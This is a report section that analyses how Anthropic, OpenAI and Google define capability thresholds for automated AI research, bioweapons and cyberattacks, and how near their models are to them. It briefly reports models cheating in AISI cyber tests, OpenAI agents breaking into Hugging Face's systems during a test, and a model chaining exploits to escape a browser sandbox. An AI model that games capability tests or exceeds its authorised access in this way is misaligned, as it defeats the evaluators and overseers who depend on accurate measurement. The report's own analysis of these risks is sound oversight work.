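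In July 2026, AISI found that the leading models with freely downloadable weights matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A government can plan with that distance without knowing where "severe" begins. Once it judges a closed model dangerous, it has perhaps half a year before anyone can download something similar. The same month, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so the scoring problem that spoiled METR's measurement of Sol affects these comparisons too.

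## Judging how close AI is to automating AI research

METR used the length of tasks that models can complete to argue that GPT-5 and its near successors could not take over AI research. The companies that build these models have more direct evidence, because they do AI research themselves. Anthropic's staff can see how much of the company's research Claude does and whether better models are arriving faster than before, whereas they cannot watch a novice build a weapon with Claude's help. Estimating the distance to the threshold from these observations is harder, because staff numbers and computing power are also growing quickly.

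### The three companies' lines

Google lists four dangers of automated AI research. Malicious actors could develop dangerous AI more easily, companies could come to depend on automated researchers they can't trust, some states or firms could pull far ahead of others, and progress could be too fast for the institutions meant to oversee it. Google considers these scenarios too abstract and new to quantify their harm, so it set its thresholds by overall judgement.

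Each company's wording combines two ideas, AI replacing researchers and AI speeding up progress.

| Company and level | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | An "entry-level, remote-only" researcher at the company | Left to a higher level |
| Anthropic, since then | All its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | "Dramatic acceleration", explained as a doubling of the pace |
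| OpenAI, High | Every researcher gets the equivalent of a mid-career research engineer as an assistant | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google | Any team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

Because of the cost clauses, a model that did all the research at three times the cost of human researchers would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's.

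Anthropic's rewritten threshold is harder to reach in one way and easier in another. A model that could do a junior researcher's job but couldn't plan a project would have crossed the old threshold and would still be far from replacing the whole research staff. But AI can now also reach the threshold without replacing any researchers, by doubling the pace of progress.

The pace of progress can be measured as a number, so a 1.5x speed-up is clearly short of 2x. But a company can only observe faster progress after it has happened. If OpenAI's "several months" means six, its models would make two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before they crossed the threshold.

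### Research tasks that became too easy

Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks, such as making low-level code run faster or speeding up the training of a small language model. A model that failed them almost certainly lacked the skills to speed up research much. Anthropic matched scores to hours of human work. On the code task, a 200-fold speed-up corresponds to eight hours and a 300-fold speed-up to 40 hours.

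Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card that Claude Opus 5 reached a 449-fold speed-up on that task. It passed the top human lines on all but two tasks in the suite. According to the published scores, these were a compiler task, where it passed 80.9% of the complex tests against a line of 90%, and a forecasting task, where its error was 5.68 against a limit of 5.3. Claude Mythos 5, a model of about the same general ability, met the forecasting line with an error of 4.51.

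Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer provides evidence that its models are short of the threshold, and stopped relying on the results. Passing at the 40-hour level is weak evidence about whether a model can do research projects that take a team months. Recent models also do best on problems with a clear score to improve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for such problems, but rarely solve complex debugging problems.

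### Asking the staff

As the tasks became less useful, Anthropic surveyed employees who used the models. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it surveyed 18, most of them heavy users of its programming tool. According to the model's system card, none thought the model could completely automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Half said it had at least doubled their productivity, and the average estimated gain was 220%.

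For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether better tools and software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and none said yes. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700% and averaged 152%.

The three-month clause makes the second survey a rough distance estimate and builds a safety buffer into the question. But sixteen people who expected the replacement in four months would have given the same answers as sixteen who expected it in ten years. Anthropic could have asked each person for a date or a probability, as in structured elicitation.

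The productivity figures are noisy. The average fell from 220% to 152% between the two surveys even though the newer model was more capable, and the median stayed at 100%. In such a small group, a few extreme answers can change the average a lot.

People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 controlled experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

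Productivity figures can also mislead when they include extra work that may do little to bring the next model closer. In an earlier Anthropic survey, employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive, but 27% of the work done with Claude was tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, such as optional dashboards.

In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had reached its capability thresholds. The models were passing the early tests, and more testing of the same kind could not resolve some of the uncertainty about the thresholds.

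### An index of who leads the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on Epoch AI's scale, from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

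Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index behind these figures from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

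The trend rests on only two readings of a prototype index, so any forecast based on it is very weak. If it continued in a straight line, Claude would lead all of the work after about another 18 months; if it were linear on a log-odds scale, Claude would lead 99% of the work in less than ten months.

Even a score of 100% would not show that Anthropic's threshold had been reached. A person still supervises at AL4, so the company would not have replaced its researchers. The pace of progress could also double well before Claude led everything, or fail to double even then if experiments had to wait for computing power. The index is a useful record of how work is changing, but no score on it marks the threshold. According to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*, which relays a Washington Post report, Anthropic did not say how close its systems were to developing their successors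 with little human involvement.

### No sustained doubling

Anthropic's judgment depends on two other kinds of evidence, of which daily use of the model is the more important. In the July card, Anthropic writes that Opus 5 does not seem close to replacing its researchers and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones".

The company also measures the pace of progress by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score, using its own version of an index from Epoch AI, and checking whether new models score above the earlier trend. Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 on the same scale, so scores have risen by about 15 points a year.

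Given the interval, this method would be slow to detect a doubling of the pace. At twice the usual pace, scores would rise about 1.3 extra points a month. They would take roughly four months to move five points above the trend, about the size of the error on one model's score. Opus 5 was above the trend, like the Mythos models before it, but Anthropic called the evidence inconclusive and did not interpret it as a further change of pace.

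Anthropic's internal measures of research speed lead to the same answer. The company says AI gives its work a "meaningful acceleration", mostly in engineering tasks and less in research judgement, but has not produced a sustained doubling of overall progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from the company's August risk report, along with growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous systems.

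The gap between activity and progress is wide:

| Measure at Anthropic | Change |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8x |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up with Mythos Preview | About 4x |
| Overall pace of progress due to AI | Less than 2x |

These figures can all be right. Suppose engineering takes 60% of the time in a project, and AI makes it four times as fast. The project then takes 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55 of its former time, a speed-up of 1.8x. Faster engineering alone could never speed up the project by more than 2.5x, because the remaining 40% would take as long as before.

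"Less than 2x" is still a weak distance estimate because it covers both 1.1x and 1.9x, and a company at 1.9x should be preparing very differently from one at 1.1x. Anthropic also hasn't said how long a doubling must last to count as sustained.

### More staff, more chips or better AI

Measuring a doubling in speed would not show what caused it, but Anthropic's threshold requires that the speed-up probably come from automating research. Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to separate the causes.

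They measure progress by *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises when developers need less compute to train a model to the same ability. Research effort drives efficiency, and it combines human researchers, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. When growth is steady, the growth rate of efficiency equals the growth rate of effort multiplied by a constant, the return to research. In the available data, efficiency, human researchers and experimental chips have each grown about threefold a year, so the constant is about 1.

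Suppose a company's algorithms improve ninefold a year instead of threefold. This is twice the old pace, because two threefold gains make a ninefold one. If the company has also begun to expand its staff and experiments fivefold a year, the formula predicts a fivefold gain without any extra help from AI. That gain would be ln 5 / ln 3 = 1.46 times the old pace, so AI would be responsible for a speed-up of 2 / 1.46 = 1.37x. If staff and experiments had grown ninefold a year, the formula would predict the full ninefold gain without any extra help from AI.

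This calculation is hard to carry out, partly because estimates of algorithmic progress across the whole development process range from 3.5x to 10x a year. On a log scale, the higher figure is 1.8 times the pace of the lower one, so the disagreement about today's pace is nearly as large as the doubling that Anthropic is looking for. The formula also assumes steady growth, and a sudden speed-up would violate that assumption.

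Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much they spend on running AI researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since the share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but even the rough size of the new share is unknown.

This input also makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of compute. A company that buys enough compute to run three times as many copies of the same model also automates more of its research. Anthropic's wording doesn't settle whether to credit the gain to AI or to chips.

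Another problem with counting AI's discoveries is that most of them may be easy ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the agent mostly takes the low-hanging fruit, people might have found many of its improvements soon afterwards, and the gains may run out once the easy ones are gone.

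An experiment would be more convincing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They also want a randomised trial of what extra AI capability adds. Whenever a new model was ready, a company could give it to a random half of its teams a few weeks early. This would miss benefits that spread between teams, but both groups would have the same access to new staff and chips.

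### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues also calculate their own threshold, *self-sustaining acceleration*, at which AI improvements speed up further improvements even if staff and compute stop growing. In their model, this happens when three factors multiply to more than 1: the return to research, the gain in research effort from a more capable model, and the gain in capability from better algorithms.

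They set the return to research at 1. For capability they use Epoch's index, on which a given percentage improvement in algorithms counts for about 6.5 times as much in their units. The remaining factor must therefore exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

To estimate where the companies stand, Cunningham and colleagues start from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. They spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. To reach 15%, staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points. They think even the fourfold figure is "very likely to be an overestimate".

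This is the most complete published distance estimate for automated research, and it shows the inputs behind each number, but it is fragile. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the current figure to be higher because the benefit of each point is growing. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

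Crossing this threshold is also different from doubling the pace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the same loop and compares how much a better model adds to future research with how much harder each further advance becomes. Progress is self-amplifying when the ratio of the first to the second exceeds 1. More staff or compute speeds everything up but leaves the ratio unchanged, so fast progress alone doesn't show that the loop is self-amplifying.

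The reverse can happen too. With a ratio of 1.2 and six months between generations, a small gain would grow by at most 20% per generation in Burtsev's model. For a while, outsiders could easily mistake that for ordinary progress. A company that waits for a visible doubling might therefore miss the point at which progress became self-sustaining.

### OpenAI's fivefold line

OpenAI's Critical threshold has the attribution problem and several others. OpenAI gives the step from the o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and says a step like that would have to take only about four weeks. But it gives no way to measure whether a later step is equally large, and doesn't specify how long "several months" is. If OpenAI released a somewhat better model after five weeks, it could count that as a new generation or as a minor update.

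Critics object that this makes the threshold nearly unfalsifiable. They also point out that the underlying measurements are uncertain. Epoch AI's 95% range for how long pre-training algorithms take to double in efficiency is 4.5 to 14.3 months. The alternative criterion, a superhuman research scientist, has no test.

One proposed replacement is to stop when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, reaches two months of work. That would be a definite threshold, but it is far beyond what METR's current tasks can measure, so for now OpenAI could not check how far its models are from it.

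### RE-Bench at Google

Google used a public benchmark, RE-Bench, instead of its own research records. RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a person several hours. Google dropped two that need internet access.

For each remaining task, Gemini 3 Pro made 24 attempts of up to two hours. To estimate what the model could achieve with 32 hours in total, Google repeatedly drew 16 attempts at random and took the best score in each draw. Google used the average score on one task because the model could not see its own score there and so could not pick its best attempt.

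Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the others. Google reported in November 2025 that the overall score was "substantially below" its alert threshold, but did not give a number for the threshold. It concluded that the model had reached neither the automation level nor the acceleration level.

Outsiders can run RE-Bench themselves, but they can't reproduce Anthropic's evidence from staff surveys and Slack messages. Only Google, however, can tell how large a gap it means by "substantially". Google argues that a model with low scores on such a narrow set of tasks is unlikely to speed up AI development. Anthropic reasoned the same way until its models passed nearly every task in its own suite. High scores on RE-Bench wouldn't show that a model can speed up AI development, so Google would then need the kind of internal evidence that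 Anthropic now uses.

Google's acceleration level already calls for that evidence, because it is about whether AI progress has sped up. A benchmark score can show that a speedup is unlikely, but Google could also examine how long its own projects take.

### Better informed, but not disinterested

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. It is right about the data, because only the companies know how much they spend on each kind of compute, how many staff they have in each role, and how often a researcher has to step in when an agent gets stuck.

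The companies also have reasons to prefer certain answers. As with the tests for biological risk, a finding below the threshold spares a company extra work, while a model that does a quarter of its maker's research may impress customers and investors. Anthropic's two main claims, that Claude leads 26% of the work and that progress has not doubled, suit both interests. That doesn't make either claim false, and Anthropic has also published facts that weaken its case, including the failure of its task suite.

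Forecasts differ in a similar way. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The questions were different, and Clark had nine more months of evidence. He may also know more than the outsiders, or be more inclined to believe in his company's product, and we can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

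Outside access could help people without a stake in the result judge how close AI is to automating AI research. Anthropic publishes only part of its internal measures, citing competition. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic says other companies could reproduce its index with third-party validation. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators monitor key metrics.

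Those evaluators would need more than the index. Cunningham and colleagues say the largest gaps in the public data are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. With those figures, an evaluator could estimate how much of a company's speed-up was due to AI and replace "less than 2x" with a number and a range.

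## OpenAI's statements of nearness, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders can't yet check Anthropic's "less than 2x" figure. OpenAI has made similarly loose statements about biology and cyberattacks, but several are old enough to compare with what the company announced next. Between February 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI warned that its models were close to a threshold, added safeguards in case they had crossed one, and concluded that one model had.

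### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for each type of danger:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic relevant background meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
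| Cyberattacks | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

A model at High needs strong safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified those safeguards.

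OpenAI's framework gives an example of its proxy tasks only for biology. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at five stages of making a weapon, from ideation to release, and whether it can use tools, for instance to order materials online. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, says the framework contains almost nothing about the tests.

OpenAI describes its cyber tests in the system cards for individual models. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that every past severe cyber incident OpenAI analysed required three skills. OpenAI uses professional-level capture-the-flag challenges to test finding and exploiting flaws, an emulated network called Cyber Range to test complete attacks, and CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, to test consistency.

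OpenAI sets a pass mark for its automated tests in advance as an alert threshold. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs all the evidence. It can decide that a model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or ask for more research, such as expert testing or a laboratory study.

### From "on the cusp" to High in biology

The first statement came on 25 February 2025, in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers an agent that researches questions on the web. OpenAI rated the agent Medium for biology, a level it has since abolished, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Several tests also indicated that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", and OpenAI expected models to cross that line "in the near future". Experts who tried the agent judged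 that it would not fully enable the average novice.

In April 2025, OpenAI found that its next major models, o3 and o4-mini, were below High in every category. On 18 June, it warned again, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), that it expected upcoming models to reach High. It conceded that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. One reason to warn early was the high standard the safeguards had to meet. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI official said that systems for detecting and preventing harmful use needed "near perfection".

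OpenAI applied the label 29 days later. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, it treated an agent that could browse the web and run code as High, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test scores had hardly moved relative to the human baselines:

| Test | Human baseline | Deep research, February | ChatGPT agent, July |
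|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 42% (median expert) | 28% | Below 42% |
| Unpublished questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% (expert consensus) | 72% | No higher than 80% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% (average) | 62% | Above 40%, no better than earlier models |

The new model did better at tasks that needed many sources. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, gave it ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. If the questions were equally hard, a model no better than o3 would get four or more right about 5% of the time, so the gain is probably real, but ten questions are too few to measure its size. Seven experts invited by OpenAI rated the agent's success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They also found errors that could set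 back a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI's main argument was that each recent improvement looked minor, but such steps could together take a model across the threshold. This is a sound objection to comparing each model only with its predecessor. If five successive models each gain three points on a test with a five-point margin of error, no single comparison shows a clear change, yet the last model is 15 points ahead of the starting point. A developer can avoid the problem by comparing every model with the same earlier model.

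But the argument shows only that a crossing could go unnoticed, not that this one had happened. In that summer's laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better on the main measure than those without it. In February 2026, a year after "on the cusp", OpenAI's models still scored below the median expert at fixing published protocols. On a set of unpublished protocol problems, though, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 40% with refusals counted as correct, above OpenAI's pass mark of 36.4%.

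### High in cyber

OpenAI's warnings about cyberattacks followed a much steeper rise in scores. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 18 November, it rated the model below High but expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future", the same phrase it had used about biology.

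On 10 December, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. The post described High as the ability to develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first condition sounds harder to meet than the framework's, which covers "reasonably hardened" targets. The second sounds easier, because the framework's condition is automating attacks, not assisting with them. A model could therefore be closer to High under one description than under the other.

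GPT-5.2-Codex, the next model in the series, also stayed below High. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reported that the company was treating a launch as High in cyber for the first time. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI called that result "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because capture-the-flag challenges have pre-scripted solutions, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the emulated networks have no active defenders. OpenAI therefore had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but could not rule it out.

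The new model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on capture-the-flag challenges and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, against 87%. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it did not operate consistently enough, and CVE-Bench is the test OpenAI associates with consistency. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the three-point gap is about 3 runs out of 102, which could easily be due to chance. If the CVE-Bench scores decided the classification, a difference of about three runs led OpenAI to apply the stronger safeguards to the new model but not to its predecessor.

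Summaries could easily leave out that the High label was a precaution. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'". In the system card published the same day, OpenAI said it could not be certain of this. *NTI's Risky Business*, by a biosecurity group, kept the distinction for ChatGPT agent, explaining the High label as a belief that there was a risk of meaningful help to novices.

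### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Six months after the first High label in cyber, OpenAI reported that a model might have crossed the next threshold, Critical. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model still in development. It cited expert assessments and internal tests from "the past few days" but gave no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

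On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met it.

OpenAI's evidence this time was much closer to the danger described in the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have been trained on the answers, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this version by a wide margin while using far less text, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

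Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that broke out of the sandbox, the sealed area meant to contain hostile web pages, and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

For the first time in this series, OpenAI claimed that a model had a dangerous ability, instead of saying that it might. The claim still involves judgement. The threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". OpenAI has not said how many systems count as "many", and its published examples come from one browser, one operating system and one JavaScript engine. It also paraphrased the last condition as working "without a person guiding each step", which could allow a person to guide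 some steps. The conclusion is plausible, because a model that can break a hardened browser can probably break many less protected programs.

The practical effect of the Critical finding is hard to separate from that of an earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test that did not involve Astra. OpenAI then paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and held back larger runs for future versions for longer. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, four days before it named Astra Critical. Its posts of 7 August and 1 September did not mention the promise to halt development.

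### What the intervals measure

| Date | Statement | Time until OpenAI applied the label |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2025 | Biology: "on the cusp" of High | 142 days |
| 18 June 2025 | Biology: upcoming models expected to reach High | 29 days |
| 18 November 2025 | Cyber: High expected "in the near future" | 79 days |
| 10 December 2025 | Cyber: planning as though each new model could reach High | 57 days |
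| 7 August 2026 | Cyber: "cannot rule out" Critical | 25 days |

OpenAI went from "on the cusp" to High in biology in about five months, and from High to Critical in cyber in about seven. Its statements look good as forecasts, but OpenAI also chose the labels that appear to confirm them. It could have made a warning of High come true by acting more cautiously, without any change in its models.

Precaution also distorts the two intervals in opposite directions. If ChatGPT agent had not reached High, models took longer than five months to go from "on the cusp" to High. If GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached High in cyber, some later model did, and the step from High to Critical took less than seven months. Both conclusions assume that OpenAI was right about the models it placed below High. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, so an earlier model may have reached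 High unnoticed.

The Astra finding confirms the warning of November 2025, because a model that meets Critical in cyber should also be above High. It had come true by 1 September 2026, 287 days after the warning. No comparable finding confirms the High label in biology.

OpenAI applied both High labels at product launches, so the dates show when it was ready to release each model. The models may have gained the ability weeks or months earlier. Astra is different because the rules for Critical apply during development, and OpenAI reported its doubts before the launch.

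"In the near future" has no deadline, so it can't turn out to be false. OpenAI applied the High label 142 days after using the phrase in one case and 79 days after in the other, but two cases are too few for a security team to estimate how long it has. Someone who read the phrase as "the next major model" would have counted the biology warning as wrong in April 2025, when o3 stayed below High. A probability and a date, such as a 70% chance by August, would have made the warnings possible to check properly.

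In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level while the company was still rewriting the framework. The expectation erred in the dangerous direction, because the rules for the highest level were meant to be ready before a model needed them. In its August post, OpenAI cited no earlier forecast that Critical was near, and it gave the public 25 days' notice before the finding.

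The pace in one area is also a poor guide to the pace in another. Cyber went from High to Critical in seven months. At that pace, OpenAI would have reached Critical in biology around February 2026, but it still rated GPT-Rosalind-6 as High at the end of October, more than 15 months after ChatGPT agent. By then, GPT-6.1 Terra had joined Astra in meeting the Critical threshold in cyber, according to Help Net Security.

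## Why published distance estimates are rare

OpenAI's warnings that a threshold was near included no date or probability. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) promise to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now, and to justify the estimate.

### What signatories promise

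The Code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the chapter's obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Each signatory writes a framework covering risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and can use forecasts made jointly with other companies, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

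The estimate concerns the company's future models, so it depends on the company's plans. A company that will triple its computing power in the spring should give an earlier date than a rival with an equally capable model and no such plans. Outsiders can't make that adjustment.

A company has to extend its scale once its model reaches the top level. OpenAI has only two levels, High and Critical, and Astra already meets Critical for cyberattacks. If OpenAI used those levels as its tiers under the Code, it would have to define a third before it could estimate when its models would reach the next tier for cyberattacks.

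Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for gains in capability after the assessment, for weak assessments, and for safeguards that attackers get around. It includes what other companies call a safety buffer. A single total would be hard to check because it combines all these allowances. If a company left a 15-point margin and its next model gained 10 points between tests, outsiders couldn't tell whether the remaining 5 were enough to cover errors.

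The public may see none of this. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, gets the full framework within five business days of the company approving it. Companies publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code of Practice specifies some of what a public summary of a model report must include, but not what a framework summary must include, so a company could leave its dates out.

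### METR's blank form

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a full answer might look like. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and based it mainly on the Code. The entry on timelines is a form with blanks for the probability of exceeding the current tier within a given number of months, and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. It also has spaces for the justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty.

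METR also drafted the tiers. A model reaches the cyberattack tier if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. It reaches the AI research tier if it does the same on realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it makes researchers more than twice as fast.

With a tier like that, a company can estimate its distance. If OpenAI had done so for AI research in August 2025, it could have used METR's time horizon as a rough stand-in. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was then about 2.3 hours, or 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. At 165 days per doubling, the rate METR measured since 2023 on its older tasks, the central estimate for reaching eight hours would have been the end of May 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, more than three months earlier, though on METR's newer tasks. The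 estimate would have been too late for the industry as a whole, but a security team could still have planned around it.

For weapons, METR found no such measure and defined the tier by example. It presumed that a model meets the tier if it does about as well on biology tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory trial, indicates otherwise. Their developers had added safeguards to these models only as a precaution. Google has since placed Deep Think below its threshold, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices found no benefit on its main measure. A developer that copied METR's definition would now have to decide whether that evidence overturns the presumption.

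METR warns that benchmark scores don't correspond clearly to the capacity for real-world harm. In November 2025, METR (2025) updated the document to draw on California's SB 53 as well. It wrote that it did not consider the updated version state of the art and would recommend it only if regulation required such a framework.

### What companies publish

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed survey of companies' public commitments. SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18%, and the best, Anthropic, scored 34%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would score 54%.

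The lowest of these ceilings, 39%, was for analysing and evaluating risk, the part that covers thresholds. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for giving quantitative thresholds. None stated the risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity, and none scored more than 10% for setting measurable targets for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. SaferAI scored only the frameworks, so a company with good unpublished estimates would get a low score. It also used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the 2026 rewrite.

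The three companies whose thresholds are best documented differ mainly in where they use numbers:

| Company | A number attached to a threshold | The gap left below thresholds | Words for distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI progress at twice the usual pace | Sixfold in effective compute until October 2024, no number since | "still far from" |
| Google | None for cyberattacks | Alert threshold "marginally earlier", no figure | "distant", "substantially below" |
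| OpenAI | A new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Pass marks on tests, used as alert thresholds | "on the cusp", "in the near future" |

Both numbers in the second column are about AI research. For weapons and cyberattacks, which account for most of the safeguards, the companies define their thresholds in words.

The table shows how little information outsiders have for calculating a distance, but it doesn't show that any company has broken the Code. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and says it uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond the policy. Any company could also have given the AI Office dates that the public has not seen.

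### Thresholds without cut scores

The simplest explanation is that companies can't measure the distance to a threshold they haven't located on any test. Anthropic's 2026 policy supports this. Because the company couldn't yet say which tests would be decisive, it asks developers for "a strong argument" that the risk is low. Anthropic admits that with this approach, companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to judge the arguments.

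This explains well why distance estimates for weapons go unpublished, but it isn't the only reason such estimates are rare. Anthropic's threshold for AI research has a number, yet the company reports only that the speed-up from AI is less than twofold. OpenAI has published indicative lines for its biology tests without saying how far it thinks a model is from High or Critical. METR wrote a cut score for cyberattacks in a single sentence. Writing a number is easy, but a company that publishes one must defend it, and none of them has the evidence to show that the line belongs at eight-hour tasks.

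### Secrecy and training to the test

Companies may also withhold distance estimates because the reasoning behind them could help an attacker. If a developer explained that its model was still short of a threshold because it failed at one particular laboratory step, an attacker would know which skill to look for elsewhere. A company could publish only the date or ratio, which wouldn't help an attacker, but then outsiders couldn't check it.

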